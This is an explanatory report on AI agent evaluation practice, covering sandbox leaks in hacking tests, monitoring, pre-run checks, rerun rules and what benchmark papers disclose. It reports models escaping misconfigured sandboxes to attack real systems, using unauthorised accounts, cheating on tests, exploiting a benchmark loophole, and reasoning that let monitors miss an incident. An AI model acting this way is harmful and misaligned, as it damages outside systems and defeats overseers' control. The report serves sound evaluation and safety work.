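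The total number of affected runs is unknown, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not give the number of incidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario and treats the later disclosures as the same issue. This is consistent with OpenAI's and Google's accounts. But Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios, and the matching name was a factor in only one, so the open connection must have affected more than one scenario.

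### Why the runs looked normal

The grader checks only the submitted flag, so the result is the same whether the agent spent the run inside the simulation or outside it. The harness had no error to report either. In a sealed environment, an attempt to reach an outside address fails with an error message, so an open connection produces fewer errors.

The six runs were also too few to noticeably affect an average. If the grader had given the wrong verdict on all of them, the pass rate over 141,006 runs would have changed by 0.004 percentage points.

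A few individual results may still have been invalid. In two of the incidents, Claude had trouble reaching its simulated target before it turned to real ones. If the target was unreachable, the score of zero did not measure the model's ability. Running a reference solution would have shown that the task could not be solved. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable, because agents often try other approaches when the intended one is blocked.

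The transcripts contained plain evidence. In all four runs of one incident, the model wrote in its reasoning that the target was real. But a reviewer choosing transcripts at random would have had to read about 55,000 of the 141,006 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the six incident runs. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results from thousands of simulations, which leaves little time for reading. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

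The break-ins were rare, but the connection was presumably open in every run of an affected environment. Testing the connection directly could have revealed the problem before the first run.

### What a check of network records would catch

A gateway at the edge of a test environment can record the time, machine and destination of every outgoing connection, and a program can check each destination against a list of permitted ones. For a sealed test, the list is short. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for partners under which the only outside connection should be to the model's own API. A connection to any other destination shows that the environment is not sealed, whatever the agent did there.

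Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly. Apparently no check compared the addresses in those logs with a list of permitted ones. Such a check would have flagged the January run when it happened.

Irregular argues that monitoring is hard because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity, and most existing tools flag the attacks that the model is supposed to carry out. This is a problem for a monitor that has to judge what the agent is doing, but much less so for a check that looks only at destinations.

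Network records also don't depend on the agent's account. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they would have missed the most worrying incident because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated and the monitors treated this as true. Searching transcripts for addresses avoids that problem but produces many false alarms, since a transcript can contain an address that the agent never connected to. Anthropic's first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and only seven runs were part of the four incidents.

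The check could still miss some connections, however. If the list contains names instead of numerical addresses and includes the fictional company's name, a connection to the real company of that name would pass. If the gateway records only the agent's own container, the check would miss traffic from other machines in the environment, and Anthropic says the machines Claude accessed during the test were the ones with live internet. The check would also miss an agent that got out through a permitted service, such as a server that forwards requests.

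A test environment may be open to the internet even if its logs show no outside connections, because the agent may never have tried to make one. If 1 run in 10,000 makes an outside connection, a pilot of 100 runs has only about a 1% chance of including one. Evaluators therefore also need to test every machine to confirm that it can't connect to the internet.

A comparison made after the run would have cut the delay in discovery from months to a day or two, but it would not have prevented the harm. Anthropic's affected runs each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one of them, the harmful material was online for only about an hour, but 15 outside systems ran it. Preventing such harm requires a gateway that blocks the connection.

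A test that needs the internet can't be limited to a short list of addresses. In an evaluation that began on 25 July, UK AISI deliberately gave agents live access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. Some agents then used outside accounts and services that UK AISI had not authorised. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and it contained the activity within about an hour. Detection took three days, far less than Anthropic's seven months, but UK AISI still identified 19 unauthorised events.

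### What changed afterwards

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Partners must verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic while it runs. For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online.

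Irregular disabled the affected test and expanded its manual review of runs. It had checked the fictional company's name when it designed the test but missed the real domain, which was not widely known. It plans to repeat such checks before each run, because people constantly register new domains. It also plans to agree with its customers in writing on each test's setup, which might have prevented the original misunderstanding.

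Anthropic's rules also change the wording of prompts from "You do not have internet access" to "You should not access the internet". The new instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the environment, whereas the old statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

Better wording can't replace isolation, though. Anthropic built a simulated hacking task that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates carry over to real systems, but even a much lower rate would matter when evaluators run a test thousands of times.

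When Anthropic scanned transcripts from its recent internal evaluations, it also found several misconfigured sandboxes outside Irregular's environments that models had made use of. None of these cases had led to a break-in outside the sandbox. Anthropic was still fixing the sandboxes at the end of August.

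## Checks and rerun rules fixed before the run, 2026

A one-minute connection test would have exposed the open internet access in Irregular's environments, and reading a single prompt would have spared the HAL team the TAU-bench runs it had to discard. Similarly quick tests can catch many faults in graders, tools and tasks. It is better to choose these tests before seeing any scores, because people look harder for errors behind results they dislike. Checks chosen afterwards therefore tend to push a score towards what the evaluator expected.

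### Before the run

The evaluator can start by running a reference solution on every task. If a known correct answer fails, the task may be impossible, the environment may lack some software, or the grader may be too strict. When a program generates the tasks, each one needs its own check, because a sound template can still produce an impossible task, such as booking an appointment that nobody could book. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) required a script to complete every generated task before a model could try it. The tasks were set in a simulated clinic and insurance office, where a fact changes after the agent has seen it.

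A passing reference solution shows that the grader accepts one correct answer, but not that it accepts others. This check would not have caught CORE-Bench's narrow intervals.

Next, a null agent should fail every task. This check would have exposed the tau-bench tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, but not those it can pass by printing the whole database. To find such shortcuts, evaluators can write simple agents with a known defect. One of Kadu and colleagues' scripts relied entirely on a value displayed at the last step, so if it passed when the screen hid that value, the task was not testing what it should.

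Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, ran a similar pair of checks on a real model to study what happens when a scaffold drops old parts of a conversation. In each episode, the agent needs a fact it saw earlier and has ten options to choose from. A program that knew the answers scored 100%, and no simple rule without memory scored above 10%, the chance level. The model then answered all 160 trial episodes correctly when the fact was repeated at the end, and 19 of 160 (11.9%) when it was withheld. Lencevicius had set a limit of 20% for the second figure, because a much higher score would have meant that the answer was leaking.

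A pooled figure can hide a leak in one part of a test. There were eight kinds of episode among the 160, and the scores without the fact ranged from 0 to 6 out of 20. Guessing alone would produce a 6 in at least one kind about 9% of the time, so there was probably no leak, but a small leak could produce the same scores.

The evaluator then calls every tool from inside the agent's environment and compares each reply with the expected one. This finds missing programs, expired keys and servers that are down. Checking only that a reply arrives will miss truncated data, the most common fault in the ToolUniverse audit. The evaluator should also use this test to confirm that the agent can't reach anything that should be closed off.

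Testing tools before a run can keep their faults from being mistaken for the model's. In *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol directed two human workers in Cairo over chat, with 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many desk lamps as it could. About 60 calls and emails to shops produced no usable quote. The email tool showed only the sender and subject of four suppliers' replies, and the phone tool allowed only ten calls, eight of which never connected. Someone unaware of these faults could easily blame poor negotiating. Sending a test email and reading the reply through the tool would have revealed the email fault.

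If a check can't run, the evaluator should not treat it as passed. Kadu and colleagues' software then reports "monitor error" and keeps the task out of the evaluation. They also dropped a planned version of the insurance tasks that would have shown the agent only screenshots, before any model had tried it. In 18 of 144 page checks the page did not fit on the screen, and 4 of 404 values were unreadable. A model tested on that version could have lost points for numbers it couldn't see.

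The last step before the full run is a small trial with a real model, whose transcript someone reads in full. This can reveal faults that no script would trigger. Ahmed and Khalil turned the Cairo project into a simulation in which a language model plays the workers, the shops and the city. In one early trial, 14 finished lamps never reached the client because the simulator model treated internet access as necessary for the workers to find the address. In another trial the workers found it without trouble, so a reference solution might well have passed. The fix was to tell the simulator model that the address was on an ordinary street next to a named mall.

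A small trial will usually miss rare faults and faults that affect only models not included in it. Ahmed and Khalil developed their simulation with Sol as the agent and based their one-page hint on Sol's mistakes. The hint raised Sol's average from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps, but Claude Opus 5.5's only from 2.2 to 4.6. They acknowledge that both the simulation and the hint may favour Sol. Adding a second model to the trial takes little extra work and can reveal such a bias early.

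### During the run

While the evaluation is running, a program can watch a few counts and alert someone when one of them leaves its expected range.

| Count | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Refusals and provider blocks scored as inability | Models that give up without a stock phrase |
| Share of messages with a tool call | Models that have stopped working, tool calls in the wrong format | Refusals typed into a tool, as with UK AISI's model B4 |
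| Empty outputs | Failed requests, blocked answers | Answers cut off partway, answers from a fallback model |
| Transcript length | Refusal cascades, runs that end at the start | Any fault in a run of normal length, such as a wrong reference answer |
| Tokens used | Reasoning settings that never reached the model, runs cut short | Wrong settings that leave the amount of text unchanged |

An alarm needs a threshold. Suppose the evaluator expects refusals in 2% of runs and sets the alarm to go off if the model refuses in at least four of the first 20 runs. If the true rate is 2%, the chance of a false alarm is less than one in a thousand. If the true rate is 30%, the alarm has an 89% chance of going off.

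This calculation assumes that the first 20 runs are a random selection, but refusals often cluster by topic. In a second experiment by Lencevicius, with Claude Haiku 5.5, 13 of the 14 episode templates that led to refusals were set in a laboratory that stores biological samples. Shuffling the tasks is better than running them in a fixed order, because an evaluator using a fixed order might not reach such a group until late.

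An alarm shows that something unusual is happening but not whether it is a fault. When the scaffold had dropped the fact and the agent could not look it up again, Haiku did not choose an option in any of 400 episodes. An alarm for missing answers would have gone off, although nothing was broken and Haiku was just not guessing. GPT-6 Luna guessed in 387 of 400 such episodes and was right in 31. Because Lencevicius scored a missing choice as zero, Luna scored slightly higher than Haiku, even though it had retained no more.

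Response time is also worth monitoring. In one round of Ahmed and Khalil's trials, rate limits slowed each step of the simulation to between 11 and 22 minutes. The agents' tools timed out, and one agent told a worker that the coordination service was down. Its later decisions reacted to a fault in the test, but the run could still have ended with a normal lamp count.

### After the run

Tasks on which every run has the same result deserve attention first. Anthropic's rule that a 0% pass rate usually points to a broken task applies only after many runs, and the harder the task could be, the more runs it takes. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten runs in a row, but only a 0.6% chance of failing a hundred in a row. Zero passes in ten runs is therefore a reason to read the transcripts, but not to delete the task.

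The rule is less useful for benchmarks that are hard on purpose. El Filali and Bedar cite Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, as recommending that frontier models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. Press even suggests questions so hard that a threefold improvement would still leave the score at zero. The pass rate on such a benchmark can't distinguish broken tasks from hard ones, so the reference solution is much more important.

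A score of zero can also be a true result. In Kadu and colleagues' clinic, Claude Opus 5 completed 0 of 16 bookings when an appointment's location changed without notice. It completed 2 with a reminder and a link to the original record, and 15 when the confirmation screen showed the new location. The tasks were the same each time, so the 15 successes show that they were solvable and the grader could recognise a correct booking. Rerunning the same tasks with the one thing the agent seems to lack is a good way to investigate a zero.

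A 100% pass rate may come from a shortcut or an easy task, and reading a few of the passing transcripts usually shows which. Even without a shortcut, a 100% pass rate limits what a test can show. Opus 5 correctly approved all ten insurance claims without extra information, so Kadu and colleagues could not test whether that information helped it.

A stronger model doing worse than a weaker one is the next sign to look for. In TAU-bench Airline it often pointed to a faulty answer key, but it can be a false alarm. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that shop, book and write emails for a simulated user. In one task, the assistant was supposed to use a discount code that appeared only on a shop's cart page. GLM 5.3 Flash, which completed 50% of all errands, used the code in two of three runs. Claude Opus 5.5,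 which completed 64%, missed it in all three because it clicked "Buy Now", which placed the order without showing the cart. The grader was right to fail those runs, but three runs per model are too few to show that GLM is better at this task.

Finally, someone reads a random sample of passes and failures, with the sample size set by how rare a fault the evaluator wants to find. Of these checks after the run, only this one can reveal a false pass on a task with an unremarkable pass rate. Olieslagers and colleagues read all 239 runs in which the graders had reported a violation of the user's wishes. They classified 96 as clear harm, 128 as disputable and 15 as grader errors, and found five violations that the graders had missed. Their reading adds a lot to the bare count, but they work for the company that makes one of the assistants, Fo, and they classified none of Fo's ten reported violations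 as clear harm. Classifications by readers who didn't know which assistant produced each transcript would be more convincing.

### A third label for runs decided by the setup

If a run can only pass or fail, a server crash has to count as one or the other. A third label, "invalid", avoids this, but evaluators then have to decide which events make a run invalid and what to do with invalid runs. Three papers from autumn 2026 give written rules for both decisions.

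Kadu and colleagues decide whether a run is valid before they look at its result. A run is invalid if, for example, the model's provider rejects the request or promised information never reaches the model. They may replace up to two invalid runs per condition and six per study. A valid run counts as a failure if the agent uses up its allowed actions. This is reasonable, because otherwise an agent could avoid failing by stalling. In the clinic study, 51 of 53 attempts counted.

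Runs in which the agent itself prevented the test are harder to classify. The clinic first shows the agent the old location, then changes the appointment once the agent makes another request. An agent that never makes that request is not tested. Kadu and colleagues replaced such runs in the clinic study but counted them as failures in the insurance studies. When an assistant never writes to the person whose reply contains the trap, Olieslagers and colleagues count the errand as unfinished but leave the run out of the trust score. Their rule seems the best of the three, because the assistant failed to do the errand but had no chance to betray the user's trust.

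Olieslagers and colleagues ran each configuration 882 times, three times on each of 294 tasks. If the test setup had decided a run's outcome, they reran it from a clean account. If two grading models disagreed about a run, the researchers usually left it unmeasured instead of rerunning it, which happened to between 8 and 26 runs per configuration. They also reran 53 of GLM's runs because a different company's server had handled part of the conversation. This last rule is a good one because it doesn't depend on whether the assistant had passed.

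The simulated user was a bigger problem. An audit of all 1,910 exchanges found that 11% of its decisions were wrong, such as failing to refuse something the task required it to refuse. To avoid discarding the many runs in which the mistake made no difference, Olieslagers and colleagues excluded a run only if the wrong answer could have changed the result on a criterion that the run had failed. This removed 32 runs, or 0.6% of the total across six configurations.

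They then recalculated the scores under two other rules. When they made none of these exclusions, no configuration's score changed by more than 0.8 percentage points. When they excluded every run in which the simulated user made any mistake, no score changed by more than 2 points. The configurations' ranking stayed the same both times. Few evaluators compare rules this way, though it is more persuasive than arguing for one rule.

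Ahmed and Khalil void a run only for technical reasons: the agent's session ended in an error, the run has no grade, or one step of the simulation took more than ten minutes. They set these rules after the slowdown that led an agent to announce that the coordination service was down, and after an expired sign-in spoiled four runs.

Runs with smaller errors are kept, and a separate auditing model estimates how much the errors mattered. It reads each run and gives a fair range, meaning the lamp counts the agent could have reached without errors by the simulation or the grader. In one run, a simulated technician refused three times to take more work, although the facts allowed it. The agent delivered seven lamps, and the auditing model gave a fair range of 7 to 11. Each run also gets a verdict, from fair to not fair. In the final round, seven runs were fair, two mostly fair and one partly fair.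 On average, the auditing model's expected counts were higher than the actual counts by 0.30 lamps with the hint and 0.19 without it.

A fair range preserves information that an "invalid" label would discard, but it depends heavily on the auditor's judgment. A person who checked four of the audits accepted 13 of their 19 findings outright. The checker agreed that the technician should not have refused. But the auditor had also estimated a 45% chance that the refusal changed the count, and the checker called this speculative because more wired lights would still have needed stands. It is therefore better to publish fair ranges next to the score than to use them to correct it.

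### How rerunning failures raises a score

Suppose a model passes a share *p* of its runs, and the evaluator wrongly voids a share *v* of the genuine failures and reruns each of them once. The expected score is

*p* + *v*(1 − *p*)*p*

With *p* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.2, 50 of 100 runs fail. The evaluator voids 10 of these and reruns them, and 5 pass, so the score rises to 0.55 even though nobody has changed a grade and every rerun was a fair attempt. If the evaluator keeps voiding and rerunning 20% of the new failures until none are left to rerun, the score approaches 0.556, the same as if the voided runs had been left out.

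Voiding passes at the same rate as failures would remove the bias. In practice, evaluators mostly read failed runs, where a timeout seems to excuse the failure, and they miss timeouts in runs that passed. The most important part of Kadu and colleagues' rules is therefore deciding whether a run is valid before seeing its result. Olieslagers and colleagues allowed runs to be excluded for the simulated user's mistakes only if those runs had failed something. Their recalculation shows that this one-sided rule hardly mattered in their study, but it could have with a less reliable simulated user. In a safety test, voiding harmful runs more readily than harmless ones lowers the measured rate of harm.

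Limiting replacements also limits how much wrong replacement decisions can raise a score. If two of 16 runs can be replaced, the most they can add is 12.5 percentage points. Displaying the new location in the clinic led to 13 more successful bookings than the reminder did, and two replacements in each condition could explain at most four of them.

Even correct rerun decisions can bias a score if faults are more likely to hit some runs than others. Ahmed and Khalil's runs with Sol took between 4 and 10 hours. If a server had a 5% chance of failing in any hour, a four-hour run would have an 81% chance of finishing without a failure, and a ten-hour run only 60%. Replacing interrupted runs would therefore increase the share of short runs in the results, which would lower the score if the agent succeeds more often in longer runs.

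Repeating a whole round until one looks acceptable has a similar risk. Ahmed and Khalil adjusted their simulation until a round met three conditions: no audit found that an error had probably changed a lamp count, every count was within one lamp of its fair range, and the auditor's expected counts were on average within half a lamp of the real ones. The 18th round was the first to qualify. They then ran three rounds with Opus 5.5 on the unchanged simulation, and one would not have qualified. The 18th round may therefore have qualified partly by luck, and requiring two qualifying rounds in a row would have been safer.

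Rules fixed in advance can still fail. Lencevicius had registered his analysis before the first paid run, but both main tests first came out as "inconclusive". One calculation had stopped three steps too early, and the other would not run because the results hardly varied. He corrected the code after seeing the results and published both versions. Testing the code on invented results, including extreme ones, would probably have exposed both problems beforehand.

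### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The label matters most when a model often breaks the rules of a test. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted runs in which the model had cheated as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as passes. METR did not consider the figures robust.

The spread is so wide partly because a time horizon magnifies differences in the pass rate. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs of ten-hour tasks, 40 pass honestly, 30 fail and 30 involve cheating. The pass rate is 40% if the cheating runs count as failures, 57% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as passes. With a slope of 1, METR's formula gives horizons of 6.7, 13.3 and 23.3 hours. A shallower slope would spread them further apart.

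CAISI suggests choosing the label by how common the violations are. If they are rare, evaluators can find the affected runs by hand and discard them. If they affect many tasks, a second model can check every run and mark the violations as failures. This is practical, but a model's score could jump when its cheating goes from rare to common.

Marking a run as a failure is fair if the instructions clearly forbade what the agent did. CAISI's revised prompt for CVE-Bench, for example, tells agents that an attempt will fail if it reaches the required outcome without using the specified security flaw. But an agent that fails for breaking a rule may still have been able to solve the task honestly. The 11.3-hour figure alone is therefore not enough to assess the most a model could do, and publishing all three figures was the right decision.

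### Whether better benchmarks would be enough

Some evaluators would rather put this effort into building better benchmarks. Fixing a fault in a benchmark once helps everyone who uses it, while transcript review has to be repeated for every model. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist follows this approach and would have prevented some of the worst known errors.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that even careful designers cannot foresee every fault. Kadu and colleagues tested this fairly directly. They checked their tasks far more thoroughly than most, then tested their checking software on deliberately damaged records of real runs. When a separate model designed the damage from the written rules and Kadu and colleagues carried it out, the software accepted none of the 26 damaged records as clean. When an outside model both designed and produced the damage, the software accepted 12 of 39 damaged records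 and rejected 3 of 16 sound ones. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the verdicts that the outside model expected, so the true error rate may be lower. But the software clearly did worse on faults that its makers had no part in creating.

Their development history also supports the reply. They found 11 defects in their own pipeline, seven of them after the faulty code had already scored at least one run.

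Many faults also lie outside the benchmark. Its designer cannot influence a provider that cuts answers short, a scaffold that exits before the grader runs, or a classifier that blocks a new model. CAISI recommends reviewing transcripts for every new model, not just every new benchmark, because a new model may cheat in ways that earlier models did not. El Filali and Bedar call manual transcript review the most important activity in evaluation.

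Transcript review can also miss errors. Real technicians in Cairo missed three of five promised times, but the simulated technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of theirs because of a mistake in the simulation's file of facts. They behaved exactly as the file specified, so no audit could have flagged the mistake, and Ahmed and Khalil noticed it only when they compared the simulated rates with the real ones. They estimate that, in runs with the hint, realistic delays would have reduced the number of lamps by an average of 0.04 per run if the delays were short, and by 1.2 to 2.3 if they lasted about two hours.

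Better design leaves fewer faults to find, and a designer's corrections are worth more than repeated discoveries of the same problem. Evaluators still have reason to read transcripts, because that is where most faults in providers, scaffolds and new models can first be seen.

### What benchmark papers disclose

Readers can judge a score only if they know how the evaluators produced it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for the same model differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still could not decide which to cite.

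The audit, published in May 2026, covers eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older question-and-answer or programming tests. Each paper gets 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five fields: the exact version of the benchmark, the scaffold and environment, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the papers on older tests averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers reported the cost of its runs, and none identified its environment precisely enough for someone else to be sure of using the same one.

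Of the five fields, the breakdown of failures is the most relevant to silent failures. A paper gets full marks if it names categories such as refusals, tool errors, environment errors and timeouts, counts the cases in each and links them to tasks. The paper on AgentBench, a collection of tests from several subject areas, has a table that does this. A remark that a model "often misinterpreted the screenshot" is not enough. None of the five fields covers how many runs the evaluators voided or repeated, so a paper could get a perfect score without reporting this.

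The audit is small and has faults, which Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe. One person did all the scoring in a single pass. The online versions of the OSWorld and MLE-bench papers failed to load, so the auditor used only their abstracts and code repositories and may have marked details as missing that are in the papers. The scores measure disclosure and not correctness, so a paper that fully describes a broken grader could still score well. Some of the papers are old enough to have tested GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the averages are weak evidence about evaluations published in 2026.

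Some recent papers disclose more. Olieslagers and colleagues publish the number of repeated, unmeasured and excluded runs for every configuration, and Ahmed and Khalil released all their runs and audits. According to CAISI, after someone discovered a loophole in the git history of SWE-bench tasks, the leaderboard's public transcripts allowed people to measure how much agents had gained from it. Evaluators who must keep their tasks secret can release a representative part, or at least describe their settings and how they reviewed the transcripts.

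The law does not yet specify what evaluators must report. The EU's AI Act requires some providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but, as El Filali and Bedar point out, it offers little guidance on what this should involve. Each developer can therefore still choose its own rule for invalid runs.
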